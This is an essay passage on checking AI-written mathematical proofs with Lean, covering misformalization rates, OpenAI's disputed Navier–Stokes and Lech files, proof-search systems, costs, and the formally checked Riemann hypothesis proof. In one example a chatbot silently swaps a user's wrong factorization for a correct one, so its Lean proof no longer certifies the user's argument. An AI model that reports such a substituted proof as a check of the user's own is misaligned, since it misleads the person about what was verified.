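The largest projects may be too big for the present method, which exports a whole project as text and rechecks it from the beginning. De Moura reports that one repository already has more than 50 million lines and that people are proposing libraries of over a billion. He says the method does not scale to projects of that size. His team is working on a more compact format and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

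## Does the formal statement say what the theorem says?

A kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, not against the paper or what the author had in mind, so a proof can pass every kernel and still prove the wrong theorem. A formal statement that differs in meaning from the intended theorem is called a misformalization.

Two lines are enough to produce one. This is a lightly adapted example from Xena:

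```
def FermatStatement : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 2 < n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

`Prop` is Lean's word for a statement, and `ℕ` is its type of natural numbers. The code compiles and looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring x, y and z to be positive fixes it.

Lean gives no error for a false statement until someone tries to prove it. It would reject any proof of this false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it would accept a very short proof of its negation. Someone who read only the theorem's name could then mistakenly report that a computer had disproved Fermat's Last Theorem.

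### The code, the paper and the announcement

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between the proposition in the Lean file, the theorem in the paper, and the advertised achievement. A reader has to know both Lean and the subject to compare the proposition with the published theorem. Judging the advertised achievement requires knowing the earlier literature and what specialists wanted to know.

Even when the code and the paper agree, the announcement can give the wrong impression. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture settles the question for three or more variables, but Liu points out in his notes on AI for mathematics that experts care mostly about the two-variable case, which is still open. OpenAI's fifth August chapter is about how much arithmetic it takes to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant. All three assessments supported its proofs but included reservations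 about how it described its originality, because some of its general methods already existed, which a Lean check could not have shown.

### How often specialists get a statement wrong

The best measurement comes from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026). Over ten months, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues wrote Lean statements by hand, but no proofs, for the main results of 50 papers that the journal had published since 2020.

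They had first read all 207 papers from the period and rated how hard each main theorem would be to state, from 1 to 5. Of the 50 they formalized, 36 were rated 1, meaning Mathlib already contained every definition they needed. None of the 50 came from the 74 papers rated 4 or 5. Some of those papers belong to fields, such as symplectic geometry, whose theorems are often impossible to state with the current Mathlib.

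The team reviewed each statement for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and misreadings of the paper. They then ran three AI audits on every file, using Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Fable 5 again. In the prompt, they asked the model to compare the Lean file with the paper and look for subtle errors, including errors in the definitions. They suggested testing special cases and said they would welcome any unexpectedly simple proof or disproof as a sign that the statement was wrong. People reviewed everything the models reported.

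| Outcome of the audits | Papers |
|---|---|
| No significant problem | 32 |
| The paper left out an assumption | 7 |
| The formalization had a mistake | 11 |

Of the 50 statements, 11 (22%) had a mistake after specialists had written and reviewed them. With so small a sample, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 35%. The sample also favors theorems that are easy to state, so the rate may well be higher for theorems that are harder to state. The team fixed all 11 mistaken statements before releasing the dataset, and nobody had found another misformalization by the time they wrote the paper.

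The omissions in the seven papers were nearly all trivial. One theorem about random polynomials is false for degree 2 and needs the condition that the degree is at least 3. Another omits the condition that a set is nonempty. A third gives a positive quantity an upper bound with the factor log ℓ, which makes the bound 0 when ℓ = 1. Human reviewers had already caught slips in two more papers, one of which had "least" instead of "greatest". In all, nine of the 50 published theorems needed a correction or an extra assumption.

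A word-for-word translation of those theorems would therefore have been wrong, and the formalizers had to work out what the authors meant. This is especially hard when a field relies on unstated conventions. A "solution" of a differential equation, for example, may have to be smooth, or may only have to satisfy the equation in one of several weaker senses. When the team could not tell what a paper meant, they asked its authors.

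The 50 statements went onto LeanEval, a public leaderboard, on August 17, 2026. By October 2, AI systems had proved 40 of them in Lean. Axiom Prover, from the company Axiom Math, proved all 40, and the next best system proved 34. The submitters used different amounts of computing and human help, so the ranking is not a controlled comparison.

Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind collection of mostly open problems, gives a rougher indication. Browning and colleagues report that by October 2 it had 3,604 statements and 511 merged fixes for misformalizations, about one fix for every seven statements. The share of misformalized statements could be lower, because one statement may need several fixes, or higher, because some mistakes may remain. Still, the number of fixes shows that misformalization is an ordinary problem in a large collection.

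### When the statement runs to thousands of lines

Mistakes in definitions can be harder to spot than mistakes in the statement itself. Suppose a file defines a prime as a positive whole number with no divisors except 1 and itself. This definition counts 1 as a prime, so 6 has more than one prime factorization, including 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. The statement that every number has exactly one prime factorization would look right but be false under this definition. The reader has to check how the file defines "prime", and then do the same for any unfamiliar terms in that definition.

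When every term is in Mathlib, human reviewers have already done most of this reading. Many research topics are not in Mathlib yet. Xena describes a proposed addition to Formal Conjectures that states the Hodge conjecture and relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. One missing definition was that of the cycle class map, which takes a smaller shape inside a given shape to its cohomology class. The conjecture is about which classes arise in this way, so a mistake in that definition could turn the formal statement into a different conjecture.

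A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups raises the same difficulty. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the classification, each one either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The original proof is more than 10,000 pages long. Axiom Math's system proved the classification in Lean, using an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti.

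The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from that library. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proofs, which leaves about 5,600 lines of relevant definitions, or roughly 2% of the total. But those lines define the sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. As of November, Buzzard, who writes Xena, had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

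### What a proof tells us about its own statement

Buzzard considers the successful proof by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is correct. Although the proof is only as meaningful as the statement, it is still evidence because most random mistakes in stating a deep theorem make the statement false, and nobody can prove a false statement unless the system has a bug.

Suppose that, in formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, someone had mistakenly defined a different group as the Monster, the largest sporadic group. The real Monster would then be missing from the list, so the formal theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it.

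A mistake in the other direction could go undetected. If one entry on the list were broad enough to include groups that don't belong there, the theorem would be weaker but still true. If that entry covered every finite simple group, the theorem would have a one-line proof, so an enormous proof is some reassurance against this extreme case, but not against a small weakening.

| Mistake in the formal statement | Example | Would a proof rule it out? |
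|---|---|---|
| It is false | Fermat's Last Theorem with zeros allowed | Yes |
| It is too weak | Fermat's Last Theorem for n = 3 only | No |
| Nothing satisfies its assumptions | A claim about every natural number below 0 | No |

The 40 proofs of the *Annals* statements therefore show that those statements are true, but not that each is as strong as the published theorem. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture lacks even this evidence, since nobody has proved the conjecture.

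A formal *disproof* of a conjecture deserves more suspicion, because a forgotten edge case can make the formal version false without affecting the real conjecture. In April 2025, members of the Lean community discussed a model's impressive results on PutnamBench, a set of formalized contest problems. Joseph Myers asked whether anyone had checked that the proofs solved the intended problems and did not just expose incorrect formal statements (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). An unexpectedly short proof is also a warning that the formal statement may be wrong.

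### OpenAI's October files

A formal statement can also accurately express a theorem other than the paper's main one. Xena reports that about 290 of the theorems in OpenAI's October release come with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and some of these files prove only intermediate results. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published the collection before some of the formalizations were complete.

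One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which dates from 1960. The conjecture concerns the multiplicity of a ring, a whole number that measures how complicated a shape is at a point. A smooth point on a curve has multiplicity 1, and a point where the curve crosses itself once has multiplicity 2. Lech conjectured that extending a ring to a larger one in a certain well-behaved way cannot decrease the multiplicity.

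The paper claims to prove the full conjecture, but the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls that "already an impressive achievement". The paper gives the step from the corollary to the full conjecture only in prose. A reader who heard only that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" would probably assume that Lean had checked the full conjecture, and running Comparator would not correct this impression.

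### The forced Navier–Stokes result

A more public dispute concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids such as water. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks, roughly, whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. The official description lists four statements, A to D, and accepts a proof of any of them. A and B assert that smooth solutions always exist. C and D assert that they can break down, and both allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. (A and C are about all of space, and B and D are about flows that repeat periodically.)

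In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced proofs of C and D. An internal model found the argument in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. According to the code's description, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the result for all of space is that for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever.

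Liu objects that this is not the *unforced* Millennium problem, and he reports a dispute over whether the formal statement faithfully captures the informal one. His objection concerns the advertised achievement. OpenAI disclosed the force and proved statements on the official list, but many readers of the headline would have assumed that the fluid breaks down without an external force. That result is harder, and Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted an AI-assisted proof of it in November. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize for its own result.

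Liu cites Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, on faithfulness. Their complaint is narrower than his summary suggests. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but dispute whether it verifies the *written proof*, because some of the lemmas and arguments in the code differ from those in the paper.

In one example, a user asked a chatbot to translate a proof into Lean. The proof was meant to show that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It relied on the factorization p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The chatbot instead used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the user's proof was still wrong.

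Lemma 8.6 in OpenAI's paper bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation in terms of a given function F. It uses m + 4 derivatives of F to control m derivatives of the solution, whereas the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. Bastounis and colleagues also found that a bound involving the pressure has a different form and a different proof in Lean.

The mismatch in Lemma 8.6 looks harmless. The written proof splits F into waves, one for each point k of a two-dimensional grid. Solving the equation multiplies the size of a wave by at most about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|ᵐ. The m + 4 derivatives of F contribute a factor of 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, leaving 1/|k|³ for each wave. The number of grid points at distance about r is proportional to r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. Four extra derivatives are therefore enough. The Lean version uses one more than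 it needs, but this does not break the later steps of its proof, since Lean accepted them all.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI said its code formalizes the paper's *results*, and it does so for the main theorems. But the warning matters to anyone reusing a lemma from the paper. Someone who uses Lemma 8.6 with four derivatives, for example, cannot cite the Lean theorem as support.

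The same question arose with the proof about the six-dimensional sphere. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formally proved a version of that theorem. Mohammed Abouzaid told Kakaes in an interview in *Transformation* that this was making mathematicians confident that the statement was correct, but that the effort to understand Alpöge's written proof and connect it to the formal one had "just begun".

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Their argument uses expressions whose meaning depends on the answer to a problem that no computer can solve in general. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but we learn little from it about how hard a particular paper is to translate.

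### Ways to check a statement

Somebody who knows the subject should read the formal statement and every definition outside Mathlib that it depends on. Judging by the mistakes described above, they should check whether zero or the empty set is allowed, whether a hypothesis is missing or unnecessary, and what happens in the smallest cases.

Readers also need to know Lean's conventions. Lean usually assigns a value, called a junk value, to expressions that mathematicians would call undefined. For natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 is 0. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, which states alternatives A to D in Lean, contains a less obvious case. The divergence of a flow measures how much fluid is leaving each point, and the file's definition automatically gives 0 where the flow has no derivative. An incompressible fluid must have divergence 0 everywhere,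 so a very rough flow could satisfy this condition by accident. The file prevents this by also requiring the flow to be smooth.

*Test lemmas* are small facts that should be true if a definition is right. The Google DeepMind file contains proofs that the divergence of a constant flow is 0 and that divergences add as expected. These tests are sensible, but they would all still hold if the divergence were mistakenly defined as 0 everywhere. A better test would include a case with a known nonzero answer, such as the three-dimensional flow that moves each point x with velocity x, which has divergence 3. For the sporadic groups, one could prove that each group has the right number of elements.

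Another method is to have two people formalize the same theorem separately and then try to prove the two versions equivalent. For example, the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem later needed an erratum requiring the pressure to be periodic in statements B and D. Google DeepMind's version includes this requirement. If another version left it out, the equivalence proof might get stuck there.

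Any two true statements are logically equivalent, so once both are proved, Lean will accept a proof of their equivalence even if one is about fluids and the other is about prime numbers. Comparing two formalizations this way is informative only if the proof relates their definitions, for example by showing that two definitions of the Monster produce the same group. Two formalizers can also misread a paper in the same way, which seems more likely if both are language models.

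AI audits have the best evidence, since they found 11 mistakes that the *Annals* team had missed. Bastounis and colleagues also used an AI audit, in which GPT-6 Astra took a little over three minutes to identify each of the two mismatches they discuss in detail, although checking its findings by hand took them much longer. Browning and colleagues do not report how many mistakes each of their three audits found, so it is hard to estimate how many might remain. An audit is most convincing when it produces a disproof of the formal statement, because Lean can check the disproof. A person then has to decide whether the mistake is in the code or in the paper.

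## Does formal checking remove the bottleneck or move it?

Formal checking can remove most of the work of establishing that a proof is correct. Once a proof is in Lean and somebody has confirmed that its statement is right, nobody has to read it to know that the theorem is true, even if it is millions of lines long. But somebody still has to get the proof into Lean, check the statement and keep the code usable. Mathematicians who want to learn from the proof also have to work out its ideas.

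### How a model revises a Lean proof

A model that writes Lean can use the checker's error messages to correct its proofs. When a proof fails, Lean reports which line failed and what remained to be proved there, and the model tries again. No person has to read the failed attempts.

*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a contest problem, which is to show that any whole number n above 10 that is both a square and a cube is at least 64. One approach is to assume that n is below 64 and write n = x² = t³. Then x is below 8 and t is below 4, which leaves only a few cases to try. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, wrote five proofs along these lines, and Lean rejected all five at the claim that t is below 4 because an automatic tactic could not do the algebra. The system kept the steps that Lean had accepted and showed the model the failed line with Lean's message.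 The model then argued that if t were 4 or more, t³ would be at least 64, and Lean accepted the completed proof.

The model solved 175 of 244 contest problems with five separate attempts at each. Revising the failures raised the total to 212 and cost an extra 77 cents for the whole test, or about two cents per additional proof. A rival method that did not show the model Lean's messages added only two proofs. Acharya and colleagues credit the messages with only four or five theorems. Repeated attempts that build on accepted steps account for more of the difference.

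### Formal proof search on open problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried formal proof search on problems with no known solution. Their system settled 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (8.9%). The Erdős problems cost a few hundred dollars each. If that figure is per attempt, and we take it to be $300, each solution cost about $12,000, because the system attempted about 39 problems for every one it solved.

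The success rates are low, but the failures took up very little of anyone's time. When Aletheia attempted the Erdős problems in prose, mathematicians had to sort through 200 answers, of which 137 were fundamentally flawed. In formal proof search, Lean rejects the flawed proofs. R in the review-cost formula is close to 100%, so people only have to read the statements of the successes and check whether the results are new.

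The 8.9% applies to a selected set of conjectures, not to conjectures in general. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), the team started with 2,649 open conjectures and used Google's Gemini model to choose 500 that were interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated proving. They later dropped eight for technical reasons. Conjectures about whole numbers are also relatively easy to state correctly in Lean.

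Later systems have solved harder problems. *h1* (2026) reports proofs of eight statements from Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection. One proof shows that nine quantum particles with ten levels each can be in a joint state in which any four of them, taken alone, look completely random. Two of the eight statements, both about graphs, had been formalized incorrectly and had to be corrected before the system could prove them. OpenAI's October release was much larger, with complete Lean proofs for about 156 of its 372 problems.

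### Turning a written proof into a formal one

When a proof already exists in prose, a model can follow it instead of searching from the beginning. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Agent*, describe a system that does this in four stages:

1. *Stating the theorem.* One agent looks for suitable definitions in Mathlib and in CSLib, a Lean library for computer science, and writes any that are missing. It states the theorem in Lean and compares this statement with the original wording. The statement then stays fixed.
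2. *Splitting the proof.* Another agent uses the written proof to divide the theorem into smaller claims. Before any agent tries to prove these claims, Lean has to confirm that together they imply the theorem.
3. *Proving the claims.* Several agents work on separate claims at once and split them further where necessary. If the meaning of a claim is in doubt, an agent compares it with the written proof.
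4. *Assembling the result.* The system combines the finished pieces, and Lean checks the complete proof.

The second-stage check finds missing connections early but does not show that the smaller claims are true. For example, the faulty proof that √4 is irrational could pass this stage, because the conclusion follows if we assume that 4 divides p whenever 4 divides p². It would fail in the third stage, since no agent could prove that assumption.

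Chen and colleagues counted 121 problems from theoretical computer science in OpenAI's October collection, of which 22 had no complete Lean proof. They report that Turing Agent, running on models from DeepSeek, completed three of these:

- a result in algebraic complexity about formulas in which the order of multiplication matters;
- a bound on how strongly properties of hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) depend on individual links;
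- a bound for random 3-SAT, in which one adds random constraints on three variables at a time until no assignment satisfies them all. The result limits how much the number of constraints varies from one run to another.

The most demanding of the three needed about a hundred auxiliary claims. Besides translating the manuscripts, the agents had to reconstruct arguments missing from them.

The agents also changed some arguments. For example, where a written proof chooses C to be the larger of two nonnegative numbers A and B, an agent might use A + B + 1, which is also at least as large as both and is easier for Lean's arithmetic tactics to handle. Such a change is fine for the theorem, but it means the formal version does not certify every line of the manuscript, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes files. The formal version also does not certify that the theorem was translated correctly into Lean.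 On a separate benchmark of 143 problems, nearly all of Turing Agent's formal statements compiled, but only 57% to 62% had the intended meaning.

### Filling single gaps

*ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower skill. It divided the reference solutions to 3,015 textbook exercises in calculus and analysis into 26,116 steps. For each step, the model receives the facts established so far and has to prove the next one. Textbooks often omit conditions that these steps depend on. For example, a solution might divide an equation by x without mentioning that x is not zero.

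For one version of the test, Xie and colleagues wrote a small checker with 18 commands and 514 theorems. An automatic solver completed 2,838 of the steps, and an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol completed another 4,889. Together they completed 7,727, or just under 30%. This result does not measure performance in Lean, where every step has a verified reference proof. In the small checker, a step may have been hard simply because the checker lacked a suitable theorem.

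Xie and colleagues also cite a test in which several models wrote many correct prose proofs in analysis but almost never proved the same theorems in Lean, often because they used Mathlib theorems that do not exist. Failing to formalize a proof is therefore weak evidence that the proof is wrong. If specialists read only proofs that had a formal version, they would save a lot of time and see almost no invalid proofs, but they might miss many valid ones.

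The steps in ProofGap all come from correct solutions, so it does not measure how well a system tells a false step from a true one that it cannot prove.

### What formalization costs now

*A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026) estimates that a skilled formalizer would traditionally need weeks to formalize a result that a mathematician can read in an afternoon. An AI system wrote the paper's own Lean proofs under a mathematician's direction.

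*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports the cost of formalizing two recent papers on Erdős problems. The largest run took 71 hours of computing, cost $624 and produced 14,592 lines of Lean. One of the papers answers problem 1051, for which graders had disagreed over a vague phrase in Aletheia's original answer. The formal version of that paper is 8,513 lines long, and nothing in it depends on whether a reader accepts vague phrases.

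Formalizing the roughly 215 October problems without complete Lean proofs would cost about $134,000 at $624 each, while reading them would take one specialist almost three years. The cost estimate is probably too low, because LeanMarathon's problems came from a part of number theory that Mathlib covers well. OpenAI could easily have paid that much, so cost is unlikely to be why the Lean proofs are missing.

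Large projects have become faster too. Maryna Viazovska found the densest way to pack equal balls in eight dimensions, and she and others then solved the problem in 24 dimensions. According to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*, Math, Inc.'s AI system Gauss helped finish the eight-dimensional formalization in five days and then completed the 24-dimensional one, which took more than 200,000 lines, in two weeks. Before Gauss helped with the eight-dimensional proof, people had spent many months writing a detailed plan and formalizing parts of the proof.

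Supplying missing definitions can take more work than supplying missing proofs. Peter Scholze challenged the Lean community to formalize a difficult theorem of his. In the Zulip Chat Archive, Kevin Buzzard recalls that fewer than ten lines reduced it to a more elementary statement with an eight-page proof. People formalized the eight pages in six months, but the ten lines took more than a year because they used a theory that Lean did not yet have. Lean still lacks much of what symplectic geometry needs. In December 2025, Buzzard said it was highly nontrivial just to state in Lean the existence of a standard space in algebraic geometry whose points represent curves of a given type.

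### Should AI-written proofs come with formal ones?

Emily Riehl argued that mathematicians should demand more of an AI-written proof than of a human one. If she is right, a formal proof is an obvious thing to ask for, because its correctness does not depend on what its author understood. The Leiden Declaration already asks mathematicians for formal proofs where feasible.

Such a rule would also put the work of checking on the right people, those who prompt models for proofs. They can pay for hours of computing more easily than a referee can find several free days. If their attempt to formalize a proof exposes a false lemma, nobody else has to find it.

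*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a paper on the complexity of formal languages, shows one way the work might be divided between AI and humans. AI agents found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. The human author read the main text in full, reviewed the proofs in the appendix, and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. The Lean code covers every step of the paper's own argument but only a few of the theorems it cites. It assumes any others that the argument needs, so a referee can go straight to those citations.

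A strict requirement to formalize proofs would be premature. It would shut out correct work in fields that Mathlib does not cover, and authors in those fields might respond by formalizing an easier statement than the one in their paper. Requiring formalization "where feasible" is sensible, provided authors also say what remains unformalized.

### Seventeen million lines in a day

The best test of formal checking so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is greater than 1 and extends naturally to nearly all complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6, …, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in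 sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ….

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the first checks as they finished. All 175,187 files compiled on the day of the announcement. By that evening nanoda, a separately written kernel, had accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche, the kernel with its own formal proof of consistency, took just over three minutes on 64. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on the four questions from Buzzard's blog:

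| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Yes. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had reviewed it |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove the theorem as stated? | Yes. Two independent tools matched it to Mathlib's statement |
| Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | No sign of it. Several kernels, in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

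A human-written proof posted the same day allows a rough comparison. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, a year earlier than planned. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on it. Within hours, readers told Vakil that AI models had helped them find problems in the proof. Checkers settled the correctness of 17 million lines of Lean in a day, but the status of the 940 readable pages was still uncertain after months.

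### Who checks the definitions, and who checks the checker?

DeMillo and Lipton raise three objections to relying on formal proofs, which they call specification, regress and utility. The specification objection is that a formal proof built on the wrong definition may be about the wrong objects. Their example is Euler's formula, which says that the number of vertices of a solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, is 2. Euler assumed that a solid has no holes or cavities. A shape like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cubical cavity inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians needed about a century to settle on the right definition.

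Misformalization rates among specialists show that this is a real problem, but Euler's formula is a poor example of it. If a Lean definition of "solid" included picture frames, the formula would be false and the kernel would reject any proof. A definition that left out some legitimate solids would be more dangerous, because the kernel would accept the proof.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) makes the objection more precise. Software can check whether a formal statement S matches an informal question Q only by comparing S with another formal statement, S′. That leaves the question of whether S′ matches Q, and eventually a person has to judge what a formal statement means.

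Someone must still judge whether a formal statement matches the intended mathematics, but that judgment can be small and reusable. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is a single sentence about the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published it in a refereed journal, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, more than a year before there was a proof. They also used their definitions to prove a classical theorem of Dirichlet about primes, which is good evidence that the definitions are right. For newer topics, software can at least stop a model from changing the question. The system in *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) settles the statements first and presents them for human review, and agents cannot change them later without another review.

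DeMillo and Lipton also predict that for truly interesting theorems, formal provers "will always report *FAILED*" because people keep refining the definitions. The Riemann hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem are counterexamples.

The second objection, regress, is that every checker needs another checker. According to this objection, a mathematician who accepts a Lean proof has to trust the model's reasoning, its translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. In fact, the mathematician doesn't have to trust the reasoning or the translation, because the kernel checks the finished proof whatever reasoning led to it. The mathematician still has to trust the compiler and the kernel, and Lean's bugs in the summer of 2026 showed that this concern was justified.

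Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more independent checkers, of which there are now 36 in a public collection. Breitner worked on verified ones such as con-leche. Even a verified checker depends on a compiler and a processor, which must themselves be trusted. But the Riemann proof could be wrong only if several programs in different languages all failed on it. Breitner also reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

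DeMillo and Lipton also worry that one false lemma in a shared library could corrupt everything built on it. That is possible in principle, but a false lemma can enter a Lean library only through a bug or an added axiom. Rechecking with several kernels may catch the bug, and the list of axioms shows any that were added.

### Keeping the code usable

If someone proposed adding the 200,000-line sphere-packing proof to Mathlib, a reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 1,000 hours to get through it. Besides correctness, reviewers look for lemmas general enough for other people to use, and a generated proof may contain thousands that serve only one theorem. Any later change to Mathlib's definitions could also break some of the new lines, which somebody would then have to repair. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), in which experts reviewed a largely AI-written formalization against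 Mathlib's standards, makes a similar point in its title.

The Riemann library has about 21 times as many files as Mathlib, and it caused compatibility problems on its first day. Alpöge had used Lean 4.33.1. Sutherland found that the copy of con-leche supplied with Lean 4.36.0 could not handle one of the proof's definitions, and that the copy of another kernel, lean4lean, could not read any files from the older version. Other builds of both programs worked.

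These problems affect people who want to build on a proof, but they do not make the theorem less certain. People can rely on a theorem without merging its proof into Mathlib. Anyone can also recheck the Riemann proof without compiling it, by downloading a 7.7-gigabyte exported file and running a current kernel on that file.

AI may take over much of the upkeep as well. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an AI-maintained archive of more than 100 Lean projects. The projects came from versions of Lean ranging from 4.6 to 4.33, and many would be hard to use together without this upkeep. Deciding which lemmas belong in a shared library is harder to delegate, because it depends on what mathematicians will want to prove next.

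### A proof that nobody understands yet

DeMillo and Lipton's last objection, about utility, would apply even if the statement and the software were perfect. They argue that people value a proof for the ideas they can take from it, and that a formal proof nobody can read conveys only whether it was verified.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, make a similar argument with more sympathy for formal proof. They distinguish a *logical* proof, whose validity a machine can check, from an *intelligible* one, whose ideas people can grasp and use elsewhere. They think a real solution needs both. In the past the two usually came together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without understanding why it worked, but AI has separated them. They acknowledge that an intelligible argument with gaps can do harm too. Their example is William Thurston's geometrization theorem,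 whose great ideas came with proofs that other mathematicians found incomplete and hard to build on.

De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof normally gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. The Riemann proof partly meets this standard. Anyone who has a fast machine with about 50 gigabytes of memory can run the program con-leche on it in under four minutes. They would then know that the program accepts the proof, but they would not have followed an argument.

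This disagreement is partly about what to call a solution, but the more practical question is what people can do with a theorem before they understand its proof. They could do a lot with the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have spent more than a century proving results that assume it is true. For example, if the hypothesis holds, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is off by less than √x ln x / (8π) whenever x is at least 2,657. For x = 10²⁰, this is about 18 billion, out of roughly 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes. A formally checked proof of the hypothesis would make that bound a theorem, even if nobody yet understood the proof.

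DeMillo and Lipton reply in advance that nobody systematically goes through the literature removing such "if" clauses, and that conditional results are valid whether or not the conjecture is true. But people who use the results care about the difference. One simple test decides whether n is prime by trying values up to 2(ln n)², which is about 106,000 for n near 10¹⁰⁰. Until November, the proof that this range is always enough assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis. (The practical gain is small, since another fast test has needed no such assumption since 2002.)

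Understanding the proof will take much longer. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had digested them. A proof about the Euler equations, which had a readable paper and a Lean version, came first, and the Riemann proof came last. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

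Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the length of a written version of the proof is about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge's earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. At 30 pages a day, a specialist would need 2,000 working days to read it.

People already know the outline of the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an unofficial guide, divides it into three parts:

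1. Over long stretches of arbitrarily large numbers x, certain sums over the primes stay below roughly √x.
2. A zero with real part above ½ would push those sums higher, so there are no such zeros.
3. The zeros other than −2, −4, −6 and so on come in symmetrical pairs, so one with real part 0.3 would require another with real part 0.7. The second part has ruled that out, which leaves only ½.

The second and third parts use familiar methods, and Lean has checked them separately, assuming the first part. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first part, which draws on a large share of modern number theory.

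The most detailed readable account of the proof is Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page working draft written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to 13 further statements, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code fills these gaps, so they do not put the theorem in doubt. But a number theorist who wants to adapt the method to another problem still has to work out why those 13 statements hold.

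Tao (2026) had warned of this risk in September, using the Navier–Stokes equations as his example. He said a mostly AI-generated solution could "contaminate" a problem as a source of further advances. Researchers who would have developed new ideas while trying to solve it may lose interest once they know the answer. But a verified proof also gives people something definite to simplify, and they can check each simplification in Lean. Rubinstein's page already lists a shortened Lean proof, dated five days after the original. Alpöge expects people to find that most of the first version was unnecessary.
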